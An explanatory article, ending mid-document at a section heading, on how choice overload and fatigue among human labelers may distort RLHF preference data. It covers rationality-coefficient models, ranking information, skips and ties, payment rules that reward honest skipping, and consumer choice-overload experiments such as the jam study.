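# Choice overload and fatigue among human labelers

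## How human judgements are collected, and what overload and fatigue mean

Developers of AI systems often rely on people, called labelers (or annotators, raters or crowd workers), to judge which outputs are good. Developers use these judgements to train or test their systems. A labeler may answer hundreds of questions of the same form, some of which show many options at once.

Choice overload occurs when adding options to a set makes people choose worse or avoid choosing. Fatigue is a decline in the quality of a person's judgements caused by those they have already made in a session or a job. Researchers have studied both mainly in shoppers, patients, survey respondents and nurses. Whether either one damages the data used to develop AI systems depends partly on how developers collect those data.

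### From a choice to a trained system

For example, a chatbot might produce two answers to the prompt "How long should I boil an egg?" Answer A is "Seven minutes for a soft yolk, ten for a hard one." Answer B is "That depends on how you like your eggs." A labeler reads both and picks A. The developer now has one record of the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer.

Developers collect many such records and use them to train a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number. For each record, the reward model scores both answers, and the training program adjusts it so that the chosen answer's score rises relative to the other's. The size of the adjustment comes from the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that converts the gap between two scores into the probability that a person prefers the higher-scoring item. After enough records, the reward model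 can score answers that no labeler has seen. The chatbot then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm changes the chatbot so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Researchers call the whole procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) write in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that having people score the chatbot directly would take too much human effort and would hold up training while the system waited for each score. Developers usually don't want labelers to write the ideal answer either. Nathan Lambert points out in *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF that judging is much easier than writing, so a person who could not write a good poem may still pick the better of two.

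A reward model combines everything that influenced the labelers into a single number. That includes helpfulness, honesty and tone, but also, Lambert notes, the labeler's psychology and the interface. Developers then train the chatbot intensively to raise that number. If tired labelers start to pick the longer answer because it looks thorough, the reward model will learn to score length highly, and the chatbot will become wordy.

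### Pairs, rankings, ratings and ties

A query is one question for a labeler to answer, and the egg query above is a pairwise comparison. Kaufmann and colleagues conclude that people generally find comparisons easier to supply than ratings, and that comparisons suffer less from bias and inconsistency. But each comparison provides very little information, because a labeler who chooses A over B does not indicate whether B was slightly worse or useless.

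Suppose the chatbot also gives answer C, "Twelve minutes", and answer D, "Eggs are a good source of protein." In a ranking query, the labeler puts all four in order, say A, C, B, D. A ranking of *k* answers contains *k*(*k* − 1)/2 pairs, so this query yields six comparisons. If the labeler only picks the best of the four, as users of image generators commonly do, the developer learns that A beats each of the other three but not how those three compare.

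Kaufmann and colleagues judge that rankings carry more information than pairwise comparisons but take more mental effort. Larger sets may still be better in some cases. Kaufmann and colleagues cite a remark by Ziegler and colleagues that in language tasks, a larger set spreads the time spent learning the context over more answers. For example, a labeler comparing summaries of a ten-page document has to read the document once whether there are two summaries or four. Kaufmann and colleagues also cite a comparison by Askell and colleagues in which ranking performed better than binary choice.

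A rating query shows one answer alone and asks for a score, such as 4 out of 5. With no other answer for comparison, the labeler has to remember the standard and apply it consistently throughout the day. Some developers ask which of two answers is better and by how much. Lambert contrasts a five-point scale that runs from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better" with an eight-point scale from Anthropic's early work on its Claude models, which has no midpoint and so requires the labeler to favor one answer. In practice, almost everyone reduces these judgements to "chosen" and "rejected" before training, which discards most of this detail.

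How a labeler's indecision is recorded depends on the options the interface offers. A tie is a judgement that two answers are about equally good, and developers commonly train on it as if each answer had an even chance of winning. A skip is a refusal to judge. Kaufmann and colleagues report that in some well-known studies, labelers could mark a pair as "incomparable", and the researchers then dropped it from the data. Other researchers don't offer a tie option because they think true ties are too rare to matter. The same indecision can therefore enter the data as a tie, drop out of it, or become a forced choice that looks exactly like a considered one.

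### Four burdens that are easy to confuse

When people say that a labeling job is "too much", they may mean that each query has too many options, that the options are too long and complex, that the options are too close in quality, or that the labeler has already answered too many queries. Fixing one of these problems may not help with another, or may make it worse.

Most people take choice overload to be about the number of options. Four egg answers are more to hold in mind than two, but they are also twice as much text, so the effect of set size is hard to separate from the effect of length. Consumer researchers ran into this problem in the 1970s, when early work combined the number of products and the number of attributes per product into one quantity, information load, and proposed that decisions improve as the load grows and then get worse. Later researchers argued for treating the two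 as independent factors, according to *Decision-aware User Simulation Agent for Evaluating Conversational Recommender Systems* (2026), a paper on simulated shoppers. The same advice applies to labeling, where two answers of a thousand words each, full of medical claims to check, may take more effort to judge than eight one-line answers about eggs.

In much RLHF research, developers train robots and game-playing programs by having labelers compare recordings of their behaviour. A developer can cut a long recording into short segments, so that each query takes less effort but there are more of them. Kaufmann and colleagues observe that fine-grained feedback is easier for an algorithm to learn from but often tedious for people to give. With long recordings, labelers may give too much weight to the opening and closing moments.

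How close two answers are in quality does not depend on their length. "Seven minutes for a soft yolk" and "About seven minutes if you want the yolk soft" are both short, but the choice between them is nearly arbitrary. Developers can cause this difficulty unintentionally, because some algorithms select the comparisons whose outcomes are most random under the Bradley–Terry model. These are by construction the pairs closest in estimated quality, and so the hardest for a person to judge.

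The best options also tend to be closer in quality when there are more of them. If the quality of a chatbot's answers follows a bell curve, the better of two answers leads the other by 1.13 standard deviations on average. The best of four leads the runner-up by only 0.73, and the best of eight by 0.57. Finding more mistakes with eight options than with two is therefore not enough to show choice overload, because the top options may have been harder to tell apart.

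Fatigue comes from the number of queries a labeler has already answered, and that number can affect answers in different ways. Kaufmann and colleagues draw on work by the economist Brett Day and colleagues, who named several reasons why answers change over a sequence of questions. People learn how the task works, which can make them more accurate. Their preferences may also shift, and their effort varies with tiredness or boredom. If a labeler's accuracy stays flat for two hundred queries, they may have been learning and tiring at the same time.

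Boredom also need not mean bad labels. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for AI models that judge outputs, includes a voluntary satisfaction survey of 11 of its annotators. Six found the task repetitive and two disagreed, yet all 11 found it enjoyable and engaging. The sample is very small, and the survey covered how the annotators felt about the work, not how accurate their labels were.

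### Skipping, cutting corners and slowing down

A labeler under any of these burdens can opt out, cut corners, or keep working carefully at a slower pace.

Opting out covers skips, "don't know" answers, acceptance of a default, and quitting the job. It is the easiest response to observe, because the labeling software can log it. But skips don't always indicate overload or fatigue, since a labeler is right to skip a pair of answers in a language they cannot read. A researcher needs to vary the number of options while holding the material fixed to attribute skips to overload, and to shuffle the queries, so that the late ones are no harder than the early ones, to attribute them to fatigue. Researchers also can't infer anything about how labelers are coping from a skip rate of zero if the screen has no skip button.

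Satisficing is the standard term for giving a merely acceptable answer to save effort. The psychologist Jon Krosnick brought the idea into survey research in 1991, borrowing the word from Herbert Simon's work on decision-making. In Krosnick's account, a careful respondent understands the question, searches memory, forms a judgement, and matches the judgement to one of the available answers. In weak satisficing, the respondent goes through all four steps less thoroughly and stops at the first answer that seems good enough. In strong satisficing, the respondent skips the searching and judging, and may agree with any statement offered, give every item the same rating, or choose at random. Satisficing becomes more likely as the question gets harder and as the respondent's ability or motivation falls.

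Krosnick also counts "don't know" as a possible shortcut, since it can spare the respondent from forming an opinion. For AI training, it is useful to treat "don't know" as opting out, because a skipped query leaves a gap that the developer can see and perhaps fill, whereas a careless pick adds a record that nobody can tell from a good one.

A careless pick sometimes does no harm. A labeler who reads answer A, finds it fine and barely glances at "Eggs are a good source of protein" will still choose correctly. Satisficing does harm when the options are close or the flaw is deep in the text, and it does more harm if the shortcut follows a pattern. *Satisficing*, a methods report from the long-running American General Social Survey, found that the habit can badly distort correlations between answers. A reward model is at risk for a similar reason, because it is trained to find which features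 of an answer go along with being chosen.

Researchers therefore look for satisficing indirectly. They can include queries with known answers, or repeat a query with A and B swapped to see whether the labeler picks the same option again. They can also count how often a labeler picks the option on the left, or flag choices made faster than anyone could read. No single sign is conclusive, because people also speed up as they learn the task, and an honest labeler may well reverse a choice between two nearly equal options.

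Labelers who slow down but stay careful take more time per query without losing accuracy. They may also report more effort on a questionnaire such as the NASA-TLX, on which people rate the mental demand, time pressure and frustration of a task. The extra time costs the developer money, but the labels remain sound. Response times and effort ratings therefore can't establish that a heavy query produces bad data unless accuracy is also measured.

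### The claim about overwhelmed labelers

Kaufmann and colleagues describe choice overload in RLHF as "a form of fatigue from excessive choices" and write that "labelers might opt out of making a choice when overwhelmed by options." To address this, they point to work on reducing labelers' effort. Bıyık and colleagues choose queries that are easy for people to answer, and Zhang and colleagues present queries in a friendlier format.

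The description combines two burdens, choice overload and fatigue, that can occur separately. A single query with thirty options may overload a labeler who has just started work. Two hundred pairwise comparisons may exhaust a labeler even though each one presents only two options. Shorter option sets would help the first labeler but not the second, who needs a break.

For choice overload, the survey cites *Towards psychology-aware preference construction in recommender systems* (2021), a review by Müslüm Atas and colleagues. It covers how recommender systems, the programs that suggest products or films, represent what users want, and how personality, emotion and cognitive bias shape those wants. For bounded rationality, the idea that people can process only so much information, the survey cites *Human decision making and recommender systems* (2013), by Chen, De Gemmis and colleagues. This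 seven-page introduction to a journal's special issue mainly criticizes the field for having paid too little attention to how users decide. Neither work measured labelers, so the survey is right to use the word "might".

The findings may carry over to labelers, but shoppers and labelers are in different positions. *The Choice Overload Effect in Online Recommender Systems* reports a field experiment with 1.6 million consumers, which measured whether people bought anything from the recommended set. A shopper who buys nothing can just close the page, while a labeler who does that may lose pay. Shoppers also consult their own tastes, whereas labelers often apply a client's written rules; Lambert mentions pages of instructions from OpenAI on ranking answers as helpful, truthful and harmless. If skipping is costly and nobody checks the picks closely, an overwhelmed labeler would probably satisfice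 (settle for an answer that seems good enough) more often than skip. That would be worse for the reward model, and counting skips would not detect it.

The second half of the claim, that easier queries help, can also mean several things. An easy query may feel better to the labeler, take less time, produce more accurate labels, or produce a better reward model, and it can do some of these without the others. For example, choosing between an egg recipe and a string of random letters is very easy, but a developer learns almost nothing from the answer. The useful queries are those that a person can answer with confidence but the reward model cannot yet predict.

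There is less direct evidence on labeler overload and fatigue than the amount of RLHF research would suggest. Many researchers test new algorithms on simulated feedback, which Kaufmann and colleagues suggest may be because judgements from real people are hard to collect. A simulated labeler is a short program that picks the better of two outputs according to a known reward, sometimes with a few errors added. Its choices don't reflect fatigue or confusion unless a programmer writes rules to simulate them.

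## Mathematical models of labelers who guess, tire or skip

To simulate a labeler who makes mistakes, a researcher has to decide how the mistakes happen. Many start from the Bradley–Terry model and add one number, the rationality coefficient β. If answer A is better than answer B by a gap Δ, a labeler with coefficient β picks A with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−βΔ))

When β is zero, this probability is one half regardless of the gap, so the labeler is guessing at random. As β grows, the labeler picks the better answer more reliably, and the chance of a mistake approaches zero. For any positive, finite β, mistakes are most common when the gap is small.

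### Fatigue as a falling β

The simplest way to add fatigue is to let β fall over the session. When two answers differ in quality by 1, a fresh labeler with β = 1 picks the better one 73% of the time. If β has dropped to 0.5 by the end of the session, the same labeler picks it 62% of the time.

With this loss of 11 points, each label also gives much less information about the gap. Statisticians measure this by the label's Fisher information, which here equals β²p(1 − p), where p is the chance of picking the better answer. It is 0.197 for the fresh labeler and 0.059 for the tired one, so a developer needs about 3.3 times as many of the tired labels to estimate the gap equally well.

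The size of the decline depends on the gap between the paired items. When β halves, accuracy on a gap of 0.2 falls only from 55% to 52%, because the labeler was already close to guessing. On a gap of 2, it falls from 88% to 73%. A developer who tests for fatigue by planting near-ties in the queue will see almost no decline, and should instead plant pairs with a clear but not enormous difference.

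Kaufmann and colleagues describe an alternative to β. In this model, which Christiano and colleagues used in 2017, the labeler has the same probability of error on every query. Fatigue might also raise that probability. A falling β resembles weak satisficing, where people read less carefully, and the labeler still gets the obvious pairs right for a long time. A rising error rate resembles strong satisficing, where people sometimes don't read at all, and the labeler starts to miss obvious pairs as often as subtle ones. Neither model describes a tired labeler who always picks the longer answer. Modeling that requires adding length to the formula as something the labeler responds to.

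Fatigue is also hard to detect from β because β and Δ enter the formula only as a product, so choices alone cannot distinguish an accurate labeler facing close pairs from a sloppy one facing clear pairs. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, reports that its training labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. If every pair had the same gap and the labelers erred independently, each would pick the better answer about 84% of the time. That would put βΔ at about 1.6 but leave β itself undetermined.

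Researchers usually set β to 1. If the true value is 0.5, the reward model learns a gap of 0.5 where the real gap is 1. This does little harm if β is the same for every label, since the ranking of answers is preserved, but it does more harm when β varies. If half the labels on that pair come from fresh labelers (β = 1) and half from tired ones (β = 0.5), the pooled choices imply a gap of 0.74. If labelers see cooking questions in the morning and medical questions in the afternoon, when they are tired, the reward model will learn smaller gaps between medical answers than between cooking answers that differ equally in quality. Shuffling the queries prevents this error, but it can't restore the information lost to fatigue.

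One way to measure β is to ask questions whose answers are known. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) describes a calibration phase in which researchers give a person a scoring rule, ask for feedback according to that rule, and find the β that makes the person's responses most probable. Kaufmann and colleagues report that estimating β this way can improve the learned reward. A single calibration at the start of a job would miss fatigue, so a developer would have to repeat it later in the shift and compare the two estimates.

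Some designers assume a rate of fatigue instead of measuring it. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) presents a system that matches queries to annotators partly by their mood and fatigue, and raises an annotator's fatigue level by one unit for every 20 further annotations. This rule is convenient for a scheduling program, but it treats twenty one-line labels and twenty essays as equally tiring. It also assumes the relationship between number of annotations and fatigue that a study of fatigue would need to establish.

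### What a larger option set buys

Even if judging is tiring, having a labeler rank more answers at once yields more pairs to compare, from 6 in a ranking of four answers to 36 in a ranking of nine. The InstructGPT researchers therefore had labelers rank between four and nine responses per prompt to speed up collection.

Some of the 36 pairs follow from others. If a labeler puts A above B and B above C, the ranking puts A above C without another judgement. The pairs also share a prompt, a labeler and a set of responses. When the InstructGPT researchers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, meaning that it fitted the particular examples at the expense of new ones. With K responses to a prompt, each response could appear in as many as K − 1 separate updates. The researchers fixed this by processing all the pairs from a prompt together. The training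 program also averages over the pairs, so a prompt with nine responses does not count six times as much as a prompt with four, as Lambert explains in his textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

The Plackett–Luce model, the standard extension of Bradley–Terry to rankings, treats a ranking as a series of choices. The labeler first picks one of the K answers as best, with each answer's probability proportional to e raised to β times its quality. The labeler then picks the best of the rest by the same rule, and continues until one is left. For answers of nearly equal quality, the whole ranking contains as much Fisher information as 2(K − H) independent pairwise comparisons, where H is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K.

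| Answers shown (K) | Pairs in the ranking | Ranking's worth in independent pairs | Worth per answer read | Worth if the labeler only picks the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 6 | 3.8 | 0.96 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 36 | 12.3 | 1.37 | 1.8 |

The gain from ranking is smaller than the number of pairs suggests. Going from four answers to nine multiplies the number of pairs by six but the information by only 3.2.

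These calculations hold β constant, but under choice overload β would fall as K rises. Information grows with the square of β, so nine answers lose their whole advantage over four if β at nine is 56% of its value at four. For a labeler with β = 1 with four answers, accuracy on a pair with a gap of 1 would then fall from 73% to 64%.

This threshold still favors large sets too much, because ranking nine answers takes longer than ranking four. If time is proportional to the number of answers, the sets should be compared by information per answer read. Nine answers then give only 1.4 times as much as four, and the gain disappears if β falls to 84% of its former value, which corresponds to a drop in accuracy from 73% to 70%. A developer focused on the 36 pairs that nine answers yield could easily miss so small a drop. The formula does not predict whether β falls this way, so experiments on the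 number of options would have to test it.

In *Beyond Labels*, Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026) give response times for these trade-offs. Their task was to teach a program to tell positive words from negative ones. They simulated annotators from existing human ratings of words and took response times from a separate study of crowd workers. Those workers took 4.4 seconds to label one word, 6.5 seconds to pick the most positive or most negative of four words and label it, and 17.3 seconds to rank four words and mark where the positive ones ended.

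To reach 75% accuracy, the program needed 1,310 single labels, 468 picks or 191 rankings. Multiplying these counts by the time per query gives about 95 minutes for the labels, 51 for the picks and 55 for the rankings, so picking was slightly faster than ranking despite needing more queries. The items were single words, and in the fitted formula each extra word added only 0.6 seconds to a pick. An extra chatbot answer might add a minute of reading, whether the labeler picks or ranks. The simulated annotators also judged each word equally well regardless of how many others were shown with it, so the only drawback of a larger set was the extra time.

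Picking the best of a large set is less useful in theory. As the last column of the table shows, its worth rises slowly with the size of the set and never exceeds that of two independent comparisons between nearly equal answers. *Parameter Estimation for Thurstone Choice Models* (2017) gives a more general result for data that record only the winner of each set. For most of the error distributions it covers, larger sets reduce the number of observations needed, but slowly and with diminishing returns. For the distribution behind Bradley–Terry, the order of magnitude of that number stays the same. If labelers' errors are spread evenly over a fixed range, however, the number falls by a factor that grows with the square of the set size. The case for large sets therefore depends partly on how labelers' errors are assumed to be distributed, and few developers check that assumption.

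A simulation from finance illustrates why a "best" set size needs careful interpretation. Huang and Perez (2018), in *Accurate, Data-Efficient Learning from Noisy, Choice-Based Labels for Inherent Risk Scoring*, planned to score bank customers for risk by showing money-laundering investigators small sets of customer profiles and asking them to pick the most and least risky in each. To choose the set size, they assigned a true risk to each of 188 simulated profiles, had a simulated judge pick the extremes of each set, converted the average picks into scores, and measured how far the scores were from the true risks.

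Sets of two gave the most error. Sets of three or more were similar, with the least error at four and five, and Huang and Perez settled on four. No people took part in the simulation, and the simulated judges neither tired nor became less accurate with larger sets, so the result isn't evidence that people cope best with four or five options. It comes from how many pairs of profiles the two answers put in order. In a set of two, naming the riskier profile also identifies the safer one, so the second answer is redundant. In a set of three, the two answers order all three pairs. In a set of nine, they order only 15 of 36 pairs, and seven profiles get the same middle score. If real investigators find large sets confusing, the best size for them is probably smaller than the simulation implies.

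### Too close to call, or not worth judging

So far the labeler has always answered. Real labelers sometimes decline, and their reasons affect what the missing answers would have contained.

Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built a benchmark around simulated labelers, whom they call teachers. A teacher compares two short clips of a simulated robot walking or handling an object, and the program calculates each clip's true reward. The rules then run in order:

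1. If even the better clip scores below a threshold, the teacher skips and the program discards the query.
2. Otherwise, if the two scores are within a second threshold of each other, the teacher records a tie, which counts as half a win for each clip.
3. Otherwise, the teacher chooses by the Bradley–Terry formula, with some chance of accidentally giving the opposite answer.

Rule 1 represents cases where "neither is worth judging". For example, a person watching two clips of a robot lying on its back may see no point in choosing the better walk. Rule 2 represents cases that are "too close to call".

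Lee and colleagues set the thresholds for skipping and for declaring a tie at a tenth of the robot's current average reward for a clip of that length. If the average is 50 points, the teacher skips when both clips score under 5, or declares a tie when their scores are less than 5 points apart. Both thresholds rise as the robot improves, so the teacher starts to skip pairs of clips it would have accepted earlier.

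Lee and colleagues tested one departure from perfect labeling at a time. The Oracle teacher always picks the better clip. The Skip and Equal teachers each add one of the thresholds. The Stoc teacher chooses with β = 1, the Mistake teacher reverses one answer in ten, and the Myopic teacher gives more weight to the end of the clip. They then trained two leading algorithms with each teacher, with ten runs apiece.

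Wrong answers hurt performance most, and both algorithms often did poorly with the Stoc and Mistake teachers. Training with slightly less than full confidence in each label, a common remedy for bad labels, helped very little. Skips and ties did much less harm. On the harder task of teaching a four-legged robot to walk, the Equal and Skip teachers produced better results than the Oracle.

This is surprising, since the Oracle gives more information. A likely explanation for the result for ties is that when two clips differ only slightly, labeling one the winner trains the reward model to exaggerate the difference. The result for skips is harder to interpret than the result for ties because Lee and colleagues, in their discussion, describe the Skip teacher as passing over similar clips, whereas their algorithm skips pairs in which both clips are poor.

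Each of B-Pref's simulated teachers keeps the same β, error rate and threshold rule from the first query to the last, even over thousands of queries, so none of them models fatigue. An algorithm that does well with these teachers can tolerate steady noise, but may not tolerate noise that grows as a labeler tires. The benchmark is still in use. For example, Kim and Choi (2026) took their noisy feedback from it in *To Go Far, Go Together*, where they tested a method for tailoring robots to as many as 100 simulated users.

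### What goes missing with a skipped query

Developers commonly drop skipped queries. This does harm when the skips depend on the items, but it is harmless if, for example, a labeler's browser crashes on every tenth query, because the developer then only has a tenth less data.

Imagine 100 comparisons between a long answer and a short one. In 60 of them the long answer is better, and anyone can see it. In the other 40 the long answer contains an error deep in the text, so the short one is better, but only a careful reader will notice. A fresh labeler prefers the long answer 60% of the time, which is correct. A tired labeler no longer has the patience for 20 of the 40 difficult cases, and might handle them in several ways:

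- By skipping them, the labeler leaves 60 wins for long answers and 20 for short ones, so long answers appear to win 75% of the time.
- By tossing a coin, the labeler produces 70 wins and 30, or 70%.
- By picking whichever answer looks more thorough, the labeler produces 80 wins and 20, or 80%.

All three lead the reward model to overvalue length. In this example, skipping leaves only correct labels but distorts the data more than random guessing does, because it makes the dataset less representative.

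If the developer records the skips, the data still limit what the true share of wins for long answers can be. With 20 queries skipped, that share must lie between 60%, if short answers would have won all 20, and 80%, if long answers would have.

Skipping pairs because neither answer seems worth judging causes a different problem. If labelers discard every pair of bad answers, the remaining comparisons may be accurate, but the reward model gets no training on which bad answers are worse, and its scores for them are extrapolated from better answers. Skipping prompts has a similar effect. The InstructGPT researchers asked labelers to skip inputs where the task was very unclear. This is sensible, since labelers can't rank answers to a question they don't understand, but it leaves the reward model with little training on the confusing requests that users will continue to make.

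### Ties and forced choices

A tie button lets the labeler express indecision without leaving a hole in the data. To use the ties properly, a developer needs a model that predicts them. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, propose one that the statisticians Rao and Kupper published in 1967. It adds to Bradley–Terry a number θ, which is at least 1 and controls how readily people declare a tie. With β set to 1:

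- The chance of choosing A is 1 / (1 + θe^(−Δ)).
- The chance of choosing B is 1 / (1 + θe^Δ).
- The rest is the chance of a tie.

When θ = 1, the probability of a tie is zero and the model reduces to the ordinary one. When θ = 3, a labeler who sees two equally good answers calls a tie half the time.

With θ = 3 and a true gap of 1, labelers choose A about 48% of the time, choose B about 11% of the time, and call a tie about 42% of the time. If the screen has no tie button and people who would have called a tie pick at random, A collects half of the ties and wins 68% of the comparisons. A developer who fits the ordinary Bradley–Terry model to these choices will estimate a gap of 0.77 instead of 1.

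Liu and colleagues prove that forced choices generally shrink the estimated gap, even with unlimited data. The shrinkage can't exceed the logarithm of (1 + θ²)/(2θ), which is 0.51 at θ = 3. Because this limit doesn't grow with the gap, small gaps shrink proportionally more than large ones. At θ = 3, small gaps shrink by about 25% and a gap of 4 shrinks by 12%, so a developer can't correct the estimates by multiplying every score by the same number.

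Dropping the ties instead overestimates the gap. A wins 81% of the remaining comparisons, which raises the estimate to 1.47. So a developer using the same labelers with the same opinions may estimate the gap at 0.77 if the interface forces a choice, or at 1.47 if the software drops ties.

A tie option could also help identify how fatigue affects labelers. Those who become less discerning but stay decisive will reverse more choices, which looks like a lower β, while those who become reluctant to decide will call more ties, which looks like a higher θ. The model can't distinguish honest ties from those called just to reach the next query quickly. Survey experiments on opt-out buttons examine how people actually use them.

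For existing data without ties, Liu and colleagues suggest subtracting the predicted bias during training. This requires a value for θ, which is hard to estimate from forced choices. They also compared the two models on data with ties, and training with the model that allows ties produced better chatbots. But they had no large set of ties labeled by humans, so they used other language models to label them. The mathematics of the bias is sound given its assumptions, but the experiment couldn't test how closely tired people follow them, particularly the assumption that people choose at random when undecided. If tired people break ties by picking the longer answer, the correction won't remove the resulting bias.

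### Paying labelers to skip at the right time

Labelers paid per answer have an incentive to guess, because a skip earns nothing. In *Double or Nothing*, Shah and Zhou (2014) designed a payment rule that removes this incentive on questions with a correct answer, such as whether a photograph shows the Golden Gate Bridge.

The developer hides a few questions with known answers among the rest and chooses a confidence threshold T. The worker starts with a small bonus. Each correct answer to a hidden question multiplies the bonus by 1/T, each skip leaves it unchanged, and a single wrong answer reduces it to zero. In Shah and Zhou's example, T is one half and the bonus starts at 10 cents, so it doubles with each correct answer and reaches 80 cents if the worker answers all three hidden questions correctly.

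The rule works because answering a question multiplies the worker's expected bonus by p/T, where p is the probability that the worker is right. The bonus is multiplied by 1/T if the answer is right and falls to zero if it is wrong. Skipping leaves the bonus unchanged, so answering is better exactly when p is greater than T. If a worker is 90%, 60% and 40% sure of the three hidden questions, answering only the first gives an expected bonus of 18 cents. Answering the first two raises it to 21.6 cents, and answering all three lowers it to 17.3. The worker does not know which questions are hidden, but the same reasoning holds for every possible selection, so the best policy is to treat each question as if it counted.

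Other rules also reward honest skipping. An additive rule could give full pay for each correct answer, a fraction T of that for each skip, and nothing for a mistake. But it would pay more to people who don't try. With two options per question and the numbers above, a worker who answers at random would earn an average of 40 cents under the additive rule and 10 cents under the multiplying one. Shah and Zhou prove that their multiplying rule is the only one that both encourages honest skipping and pays the minimum to a worker whose attempted answers to the hidden questions are all wrong. It still pays the starting 10 cents to someone who skips everything, but they show that no workable rule can avoid this while keeping the right incentives.

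For pairwise comparisons, the confidence threshold T must be above one half, since a worker can always be at least 50% sure of one of the two options. In the Golden Gate Bridge task, Shah and Zhou raised the bonus by 50% for each correct answer, which corresponds to a threshold of two thirds. A labeler with β = 1 whose confidence matched the Bradley–Terry probabilities would then skip pairs with a gap below 0.69. If fatigue halved β and the labeler noticed, the cutoff would double to 1.39. In principle, then, fatigue under this rule would lead to skips, which a developer can count, instead of wrong answers.

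Shah and Zhou tested the rule on nine tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. The tasks included identifying dog breeds, naming the regions that flags came from, and transcribing blurred text. For each task, 35 workers received a fixed payment per correct answer, 35 could skip under the new rule, and 35 used an extended version in which they also stated their confidence.

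Under the new rules, workers got a much smaller share of their attempted questions wrong, at a similar or lower total cost. That would be expected if people skip the hard questions, so Shah and Zhou also compared the final answers after a majority vote, using 3 to 11 workers per question. On the five multiple-choice tasks, the skip rule gave fewer errors in most cases, and often cut them by half or more.

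This evidence is encouraging, but Shah and Zhou call it preliminary. Workers worked under the payment rule only briefly and for small sums, and Shah and Zhou would not have expected moderately different payments to change the results much, so it is hard to credit the exact formula. The workers who could skip also had a new payment scheme, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of skipping from the effect of payment. It also didn't track whether errors or skips increased over a session. The theory treats a worker's confidence as fixed, but a labeler can often become more confident by reading more carefully, and a tired one may prefer to skip and save the effort.

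The rule also leaves the developer with missing data. Shah and Zhou point out that skipped labels are not missing at random, because workers skip difficult questions more often. They suggest sending the questions that many people skip to an expert or to more workers. This would supply labels that the developer would lose by simply dropping those questions.

Preference labels are harder to check because many have no known answer. A developer could hide test pairs on which the research team agrees among the others, but would then be paying labelers to share the team's taste. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) instead adapts a payment rule from auction theory under which people do best by reporting what they actually prefer. It allows each person a separate rationality parameter β, estimated from that person's own comparisons, and its guarantees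 hold as long as everyone is at least somewhat rational. But each β is fixed, so the analysis does not cover a labeler whose judgement declines during the job.

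## Experiments on the number of options

In the formulas above, a larger option set helps only if β does not fall much as the set grows. Researchers have tested something close to this dozens of times since 2000, but nearly always on people choosing for themselves, from jams, chocolates, pens, restaurants or possible dates. These choices have no correct answer, so the researchers rarely measured accuracy. They recorded whether people chose anything and how satisfied they were afterwards. The results conflict badly, partly because the usual experiment is poor at detecting overload.

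### Six jams or twenty-four

In the best-known experiment, reported in *When Choice Is Demotivating* (2000), the psychologists Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper put out either 6 or 24 exotic jams on a tasting table in an upscale grocery store. Every shopper who came to the table received a coupon for $1 off any jam of that brand, and the redeemed coupons showed who had bought jam.

| | 6 jams | 24 jams |
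|---|---|---|
| Shoppers who passed the table | 260 | 242 |
| Shoppers who stopped | 104 (40%) | 145 (60%) |
| Shoppers who bought jam | 31 | 4 |
| Buyers as a share of those who stopped | 30% | 3% |
| Buyers as a share of all who passed | 12% | 1.7% |

The usually quoted purchase rates, 30% and 3%, count only the shoppers who stopped. The display of 24 drew a bigger crowd, and if the extra people were merely curious, they would lower the share of buyers even without overload. Dividing by everyone who walked past avoids this problem, and the rates still differ about sevenfold.

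Iyengar and Lepper also had people choose from 6 or 30 exotic chocolates. Those with 30 found the choice more enjoyable, but also harder and more frustrating. They rated the chocolate they picked 5.5 out of 7, compared with 6.3 in the other group. Only 12% of them took a box of chocolates instead of money as payment, compared with 48% of those who chose from 6. In another of their studies, students wrote worse essays when they had more topics to choose from. That study is closer to labeling because it measured the quality of people's work, though the students didn't necessarily choose worse topics.

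### Failed replications and an average near zero

Benjamin Scheibehenne repeated the jam study with 504 shoppers in an upscale German supermarket and found no overload. Rainer Greifeneder found no difference between small and large sets of exotic chocolates in the laboratory, and Scheibehenne also found no overload with jelly beans. Both researchers pointed to small differences in culture and procedure between their experiments and the originals, but if such small differences can remove the effect, it is not very robust.

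For *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (2010), Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd collected every experiment they could find, published or not. They combined 63 conditions from 50 experiments, with 5,036 participants. On average, the experiments compared a set of 7 options with a set of 34. For each condition, they expressed the difference between the small-set and large-set groups in standard deviations, where a positive number means overload and a negative number means people did better with more options. The original jam study scored 0.77 and the German one scored 0.02.

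The mean across all 63 conditions was also 0.02, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.12. A mean near zero could arise because the number of options hardly matters, or because having more options hurts in some settings and helps in others. The results varied more than chance would predict, with an estimated standard deviation of about 0.35 in the true effects. If those effects follow a bell curve, roughly one setting in six has an overload effect above 0.37, a nontrivial effect. But most of the excess variation disappeared when Scheibehenne and colleagues removed the six highest and six lowest results, and the mean stayed near zero.

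Scheibehenne and colleagues also looked for features of the experiments that predicted the result. Experiments in journals showed more overload than unpublished ones, with a difference in effect size of 0.27, and later experiments showed less than earlier ones, so the early literature probably exaggerated the effect. People with expertise or clear prior preferences did better with large sets than other people did, with a difference of 0.50. Whether the choice was real or hypothetical made no detectable difference, and neither did the number of options in the large set. The researchers fitted both a straight line and a curve to the relationship between set size and overload, and the curve explained only 2% of the variation.

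Some of the sharpest contrasts appear within single experiments. Greifeneder and colleagues had people choose among 6 or 30 pencils. The effect was −0.12 when the descriptions covered one attribute and 0.81 when they covered six. With MP3 players, it rose from −0.28 with four attributes to 0.54 with nine. In an experiment on chocolates by Inbar and colleagues, the effect was 0.08 for people who could take their time and 1.21 for people under time pressure, though each condition had only 21 people. Scheibehenne and colleagues had also found overload in an earlier experiment on charities, when participants knew they would have to justify their choice.

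### The argument between the two teams

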